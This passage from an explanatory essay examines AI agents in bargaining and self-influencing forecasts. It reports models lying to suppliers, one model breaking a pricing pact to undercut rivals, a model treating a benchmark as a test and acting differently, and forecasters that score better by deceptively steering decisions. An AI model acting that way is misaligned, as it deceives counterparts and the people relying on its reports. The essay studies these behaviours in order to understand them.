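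The researchers then added a procedure for each turn. The model proposes five different moves, a second model plays the opponent based on past behavior, and the two simulate the rest of the negotiation for each move. The system makes the move with the best simulated result. They tried this with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 in two bargaining games and both roles, and it raised average earnings in all 12 combinations. Longer thinking, which they tried in eight of the combinations, lowered average earnings in four.

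These results support Maloo's view that a model can simulate an opponent if something prompts it to, and that more reasoning alone is an unreliable substitute. But the engineers had already decided that there was an opponent to simulate. They also proved that no single strategy is best against every opponent in these bargaining games, so a purchasing assistant can't rely on one fixed way of haggling.

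Memory of past games didn't reliably help either. In *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026), notes from an earlier session raised GPT-5.4's winnings by about 115 chips per session and lowered Kimi K2's by about 109. The experiment had only ten pairs of sessions for each model, so both differences could be due to chance.

### Opponents nobody announced

A message from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the market in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings, shows how a friendly tone can give away a bargaining position. A buyer's agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls while explaining that its owner had let it spend up to $5 on a gift for itself. A seller who wanted the best price could have asked for $4.99.

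In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude agent ran a small shop for the company's staff, some of whom set out to manipulate it. In the first phase, they talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs used newer models, gave the agent better tools and revised its instructions, but added no special defenses. The agent became much better at ordinary trade, such as finding products and setting profitable prices, but remained easy to manipulate.

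A staff member claimed that an entire part of the company had voted to name the shop's AI chief executive "Big Dawg," and the shopkeeper accepted this without evidence. The staff member then proposed "Big Mihir," after a colleague, and the shopkeeper announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive. In another case, an engineer offered a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, and the agents were ready to go through with it until someone mentioned a 1958 US law against such contracts. The onion contract is weaker evidence, because an agent might not know an obscure law even when the customer is honest.

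The AI chief executive was a Claude model, which Anthropic had added partly to stop the shopkeeper from being too generous. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic attributes this to blind spots the two agents shared because they ran on the same model. A purchasing assistant that deferred suspicious cases to another copy of itself might produce the same result.

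Anthropic later let reporters at The Wall Street Journal try to trick the shopkeeper. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the reporters talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock.

Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of these problems, because the agents made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. This agrees with the first step of Maloo's argument. But the evidence is a set of memorable failures, and nobody counted how many tricks the agent saw through. The staff's requests also got easier to handle over time, partly because the staff had grown tired of pressing for discounts.

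Newer models are much less consistently fair and accommodating than the ones Maloo described. Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. However, a model's bluffing doesn't prove that it can detect a bluff.

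Epoch AI notes that the simulation includes suppliers who try to exploit the model. The final balance reflects bargaining along with everything else involved in running the business, so it doesn't show how often a model spots a dishonest supplier. Even the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, averages $15,515, about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn.

A contest between models comes closer to testing recognition. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes three models running neighboring vending machines. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day, Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and matched its price.

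Opus 5 recognized the trick, but only after losing a day's sales to an offer that had looked cooperative. It also knew from the start that it was competing, and its sales dropping to zero was very clear evidence. A purchasing assistant that pays a few cents too much per bracket gets no such signal. None of these cases tests the same model on both an honest request and a manipulative one that looks like it, so it remains largely unknown how often current models recognize an opponent they haven't been told about.

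### The cost of false suspicion

A model that treated everyone as an opponent would do badly in a mostly honest market, even though it would catch every bluff. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Claude agents traded books for employees who each wanted a good summer read. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because the agents knew too little about what the employees liked. More suspicion wouldn't have given them that information, and it might have kept them from sharing what they did know.

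新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which leads on AA-Omniscience v1.1, ranked 12th at running the simulated vending machine. The model identified the simulation as a test and recalled details from the paper describing it. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible setup and customer complaints as exam questions. It also haggled weakly and placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

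The model was partly right, because the benchmark does include suppliers who cheat or go bankrupt. But a simulated supplier still gives a discount on a large order. Only the money in the account counted toward the score, so recognizing the test could help only if it led to better decisions. The report doesn't establish that suspicion caused the small orders, since a cautious model might have placed them anyway.

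Even a good detector will flag many honest partners if opponents are rare. Suppose one supplier email in 20 contains a bluff, and a detector flags 90 percent of the bluffs and 10 percent of the honest emails. Out of 1,000 emails, it flags 45 bluffs and 95 honest ones. If the firm responds to a flag by asking for the steel mill's notice of a price increase, honest suppliers lose a few minutes. If it responds by placing smaller orders, it avoids 45 bluffs but gives up bulk discounts from honest suppliers 95 times.

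Some safeguards work without any detector because they apply to everyone. One of the most effective changes in Project Vend was to make the shopkeeper look up prices and delivery times before it quoted them. The purchasing firm could keep its maximum price in a separate program that only accepts or rejects offers, so that the assistant couldn't reveal the figure. The firm could also vary its order dates at random to make it harder for the sales manager to raise prices just before an order. Some orders would then fall on worse days, but that may cost less than being predictable.

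Suspicion can also change how a partner behaves. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026) illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*. Two players who cooperate get 6 points each, and two who defect get 2 each. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If the partner cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, an agent that always defects gets 10 points once and 2 in every later round, for a total of 28 over ten rounds, while an agent that always cooperates gets 60.

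An earlier type of agent, designed to predict its opponent's next move, could fall into this trap. After the first round, it could correctly predict that the opponent would defect, and defecting is the best reply to that prediction. But it didn't recognize that the opponent was defecting because of the agent's own last move.

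## Recognizing that a prediction will change its own outcome

A prediction can also change its own outcome when the forecaster has no opponent. For example, the purchasing assistant's forecast of a steady price led to the huge order that made the price jump.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term *self-fulfilling prophecy* for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, Merton illustrated the idea with an invented bank run but mainly applied it to racial discrimination.

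A *self-fulfilling* forecast helps cause the outcome it predicts, while a *self-defeating* forecast prevents it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. In the first, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, so the doctors stop life-saving treatment and the patient dies. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in the hospital, so the staff arrange extra care and the patient stays home.

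A detector that counts errors can flag the self-defeating forecasts because they start to look wrong. The self-fulfilling ones look right, as the typhoid physician's hunches did, and the forecasts' record improves as doctors rely on them more. To find the mistake, the hospital would need to know what happened to similar patients whose doctors continued treatment.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that invalidated it. The investor George Soros calls this kind of feedback reflexivity and doesn't claim to have discovered it. In *Fallibility, Reflexivity and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, Soros (2014) complains that economists ignored something so commonsensical because they wanted universal laws like those of physics.

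### A forecast with 200 readers

Suppose a developer sells the purchasing assistant to 200 firms that all buy from the same supplier. Without any forecasts, the price would hold in 80 percent of months. The firms risk large orders only when they expect the price to hold, and those orders push the price up. Suppose also that when the assistant gives every firm a probability q that the price will hold, the actual probability becomes 0.8 − 0.6q.

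The developer starts with the old records and publishes 0.8. The firms order heavily, and the probability falls to 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.32. The developer retrains the assistant on the new results and publishes 0.32, the firms hold back, and the probability rises to 0.61. The next values are 0.44 and 0.54. Each forecast is on the opposite side of 0.5 from the one before and 0.6 times as far away, so the forecasts settle at 0.5, which remains accurate after the firms act on it.

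A developer who didn't know about the feedback would see the market seem to change after every update, and might respond by retraining more often. Retraining happens to work here, but it would fail if the firms reacted twice as strongly. Suppose the probability is 1.1 − 1.2q, cut off at 0 and 1. A forecast of 0.5 would still be correct, but starting from 0.6, retraining would produce forecasts of 0.38, 0.64, 0.33 and 0.71. The swings would grow until the forecasts alternated between 0 and 1.

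In a bank run, a higher forecast of failure makes failure more likely. Suppose that when analysts publish a probability q that a bank will fail, the actual probability becomes 3q² − 2q³. This curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, because a low forecast moves few depositors and raising an already high one moves few more. Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 equal the probabilities they produce. If the analysts start at 0.4 and repeatedly update to the new probability, their forecasts fall to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.10, and the bank becomes safe. If they start at 0.6, their forecasts climb toward 1 and the bank fails. The forecast ends up accurate either way, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one starting point over the other.

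### Stable and optimal models

In 2020, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, together with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, turned this feedback into a general theory of machine learning. They write D(θ) for the data that result when someone deploys a model with settings θ. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it causes:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the loss on one case.

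A model is *stable* if no other model would do better on the data that the stable model causes, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. A model is *optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that the model itself would cause.

In the bracket example, if the loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the forecast of 0.5 is stable and optimal, with an average loss of 0.25. A private forecast of 0.8 that no firm acted on would have had an average loss of 0.16, so publishing the forecast made the price harder to predict.

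A stable model need not be optimal. Suppose viewers would watch 70 percent of one kind of clip and 30 percent of another, and a video platform displays clips more prominently when it expects people to watch them. The chance that a viewer watches rises by 2 points for every 10 points the forecast is above 50 percent, and falls by 2 points for every 10 points it is below. The stable forecast for the popular clips is 75 percent, because the prominence that comes with that forecast raises viewing from 70 percent to 75.

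The formula in the 2020 paper, however, gives an optimal forecast of 83 percent, even though viewers then watch only 77 percent of these clips. The exaggerated forecast has a slightly lower average loss, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because it makes viewing more certain and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to *learning*, which means fitting the current data.

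The four researchers also proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the loss's gradient can change. For squared loss in the bracket example, γ and β are equal, so retraining settles when the response's slope is between −1 and 1. This is why it settled with a slope of −0.6 and failed to settle with −1.2.

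When the data respond only weakly to the model, stable and optimal models are also close together, under some further conditions on the loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) emphasizes that in general they can be far apart. A developer can check stability by retraining on current data and comparing the results. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains that optimality is harder to check because the developer would have to know how well every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce.

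### Whether reflexive events can be predicted

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern's argument with a proof. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, and Simon studied election forecasts that might lead voters to join the likely winner or help the underdog. They showed that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, without sudden jumps, at least one possible public forecast will come true.

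The proof can be drawn in a square, with the forecast on the horizontal side and the resulting outcome on the vertical side, both running from 0 to 1. A forecast comes true wherever the response curve meets the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. An unbroken curve that runs from the left side to the right without leaving the square must touch that diagonal somewhere.

But responses to a forecast can change abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a school gives extra help to every student whose forecast chance of graduating is below 60 percent, and that a certain type of student graduates 75 percent of the time with help and 50 percent of the time without it. For these students, a forecast below 60 percent leads to a 75 percent graduation rate, and a forecast of 60 percent or higher leads to a 50 percent rate, so no forecast can be accurate.

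*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) avoids this problem by choosing forecasts partly at random. If the school assigns 59 percent to about two in five of these students and 60 percent to the rest, about 60 percent of them graduate overall. The forecasts then pass any calibration check that treats 59 and 60 percent as nearly the same.

Perdomo also proved that a system can find such forecasts efficiently without knowing how people will respond. The system forecasts one case at a time and chooses each forecast to offset its accumulated errors on similar cases. The final predictor picks at random among the rules the system used to make these forecasts. Its calibration error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a hundred times as many cases cut the error to about a tenth.

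Morgenstern was therefore too pessimistic about repeated forecasts. The result helps little with the firm's unusually large order, because the system needs many cases in which people respond the same way.

Perdomo also points out that a calibrated forecast can be useless. Suppose an event's probability is always one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or lower, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50 percent and just above 50 percent is calibrated. But these forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their average squared loss is about 0.25, the highest possible here. A forecast of 0 would make the event happen 1 percent of the time, and a forecast of 100 percent would make it happen 99 percent of the time, so either would have an average squared loss of only 0.01.

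A firm that checked only calibration would approve the useless forecaster. Choosing the forecast with the lowest loss isn't safe either. If the event is a bank failure, forecasts of 0 and 100 percent are equally accurate, but the forecast of 100 percent causes the bank to fail.

The most accurate forecast may not produce the best result. If the developer of the purchasing assistant wanted steady prices above all, it would publish a probability of 0 that the price will hold. The firms would keep their orders small, and the price would hold 80 percent of the time, more often than after any other forecast. But the firms would soon stop believing the assistant and respond differently. A developer whose forecasts have this much influence has to decide which outcomes it wants, because accuracy alone can't determine which forecast to publish.

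### Who reads a forecast and how many copies give it

To recognize that its prediction will affect the outcome, a system needs to know who reads the prediction and how much they act on it. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) studies this effect in prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a public probability. The paper argues that a price changes behavior most when it is public, credible and lasting. Donors, party officials and journalists tend to react to the price more than voters do.

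After the presidential debate in June 2024, the price of a bet on Donald Trump on the prediction market Polymarket rose by 11 points, but only 2 points of that rise remained four hours later. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, the price rose by about as much and stayed up. Nechepurenko expects the second change to have had much more influence. That expectation is plausible, but it comes from an index that relies partly on rough estimates, and Nechepurenko doesn't measure how donors or voters responded.

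The quality of a recommendation also depends on how many people receive it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that a quiet road is a good recommendation for one driver but not for everyone leaving a concert.

In the bracket example, the price's chance of holding falls by 0.3 percentage points for each firm whose forecast rises from 0 to 100 percent. If only one firm used the assistant, the assistant could ignore this effect. With 200 firms, the response has the slope of −0.6 used above, and with 334 or more it is steeper than −1, so retraining no longer settles. But a copy of the assistant that receives only its own firm's invoices has the same input before its first forecast in all three cases, so it can't infer how many other copies there are and has to be told.

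Engineers can measure a forecast's influence by experiment. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose giving out forecasts at random and comparing what happens. Ordinary forecasts wouldn't work for this, because cases with high forecasts differ from cases with low ones in other ways. If the event has probability a after one forecast and b after the other, the estimated minimum number of cases in each group is

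3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²],

using the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms.

Suppose the developer gives all 200 firms the same random forecast each month, either 0 or 100 percent. The price then holds with probability 0.8 or 0.2, and by the formula the test needs 6 months per group. If a single firm runs the test alone, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.797, and it needs about 137,000 months per group. Even with that many, the test would miss the effect by chance about half the time. The developer could therefore detect the influence within a year or two, but a single copy realistically could not.

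The firms get bad advice while the test runs. Giving doctors random forecasts of which patients will die would be much harder to justify. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) built a detector for changes that a model's own predictions cause in a stream of data. It had few false alarms, but they found that ordinary drift can hide the model's influence, as a tariff could if it were introduced during the developer's test.

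*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) describes a deliberately speculative bad scenario for markets with AI agents. Traders who use similar models may coordinate without agreeing to, and a flaw in a popular model affects all its users at once. But the paper also cites experiments in which traders based on language models behaved quite differently from each other and coordinated less than simpler learning programs did. So 200 copies of a model may have less combined influence than 200 identical forecasts would.

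Central banks already have a version of this problem. They look at market prices to learn what traders know, but those prices partly reflect what traders think the central bank will do. To extract new information, the bank has to subtract its own influence, which requires understanding how traders interpret the bank's actions. Brunnermeier argues that this becomes impossible if the traders are AI agents whose reasoning nobody can follow. The paper does not measure this effect, but it suggests that supervisors test whether banks could keep operating if a widely used model failed or its provider suddenly withdrew it.

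### Forecasting each action separately

If a forecast affects the price only through the firm's order, the assistant can give a separate forecast for each order the firm might place. It might estimate an 80 percent chance that the price will hold after an order for 500 brackets and a 30 percent chance after one for 5,000. Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that such *conditional forecasts* remove the original feedback. With 200 firms, the assistant would have to condition the forecast on all their orders, since one firm's order hardly affects the price.

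Conditional forecasts create a new problem if the forecaster tries to maximize its accuracy score, because it can raise that score by steering the firm toward the more predictable option. Suppose the firm wants the price to hold, and the probability that it will is 50 percent at supplier A and 25 percent at supplier B. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so scores are negative and closer to zero is better.

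If the forecaster is honest, the firm picks A and the forecaster's average score is −0.69. If the forecaster claims that A has only a 20 percent chance, the firm picks B. The forecaster was honest about B, so its average score is −0.56. It does better by lying, and nobody finds out, because the firm never buys from A. Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that when there is one forecaster and the firm always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this.

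Hudson proposes having at least two forecasters compete. Each forecaster's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, and the firm believes the most favorable forecast for each option. If one forecaster lies about A while the other is honest, the firm still picks A. The honest forecaster's average accuracy is −0.69 and the liar's is −0.92, so the liar loses by about 0.22 points. If both lie, either can gain the same amount by switching to the truth. Neither gains from steering the firm toward a more predictable supplier, because the other's accuracy would improve too.

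Hudson also explains how an AI system could learn to steer outcomes without anyone intending it. For example, the system might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or developers might keep choosing the systems with the best records. In toy experiments, competitive training improved the forecasts and the decisions, and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

The main proof assumes that the forecasters know the true probabilities. Two copies of the same language model might make the same mistake about supplier A, and competition wouldn't correct it because both would get the same score.

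### Whether language models notice their own influence

No published experiment appears to test whether language models flag that their answer will affect the outcome they are predicting. The closest evidence concerns how well models predict their own behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models how often they would, for example, give in to pushback or lie under pressure, then compared the answers with what the models did.

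The correlation was 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when the researchers asked about capable AI agents in general, so the models showed no special knowledge of themselves. This could matter for a model with many copies, because it would have to predict the copies' advice in order to forecast their combined effect.

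Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behavior. The models learned to make some narrow predictions about themselves, but the training changed the behavior they were predicting. A developer teaching a model about its own influence could run into the same problem, because the training might change the model's advice.

Researchers could use the bracket example to test directly whether a model recognizes that its prediction will change the outcome. They would ask the model twice for the probability that the price will hold, changing only one sentence about who will use the answer. In one version nobody will act on it, while in the other 200 firms will, and the prompt describes how their orders affect the price. The right answers are 80 percent for the first version and 50 percent for the second, so a model that gives 80 percent both times has not accounted for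 the effect of its own prediction.
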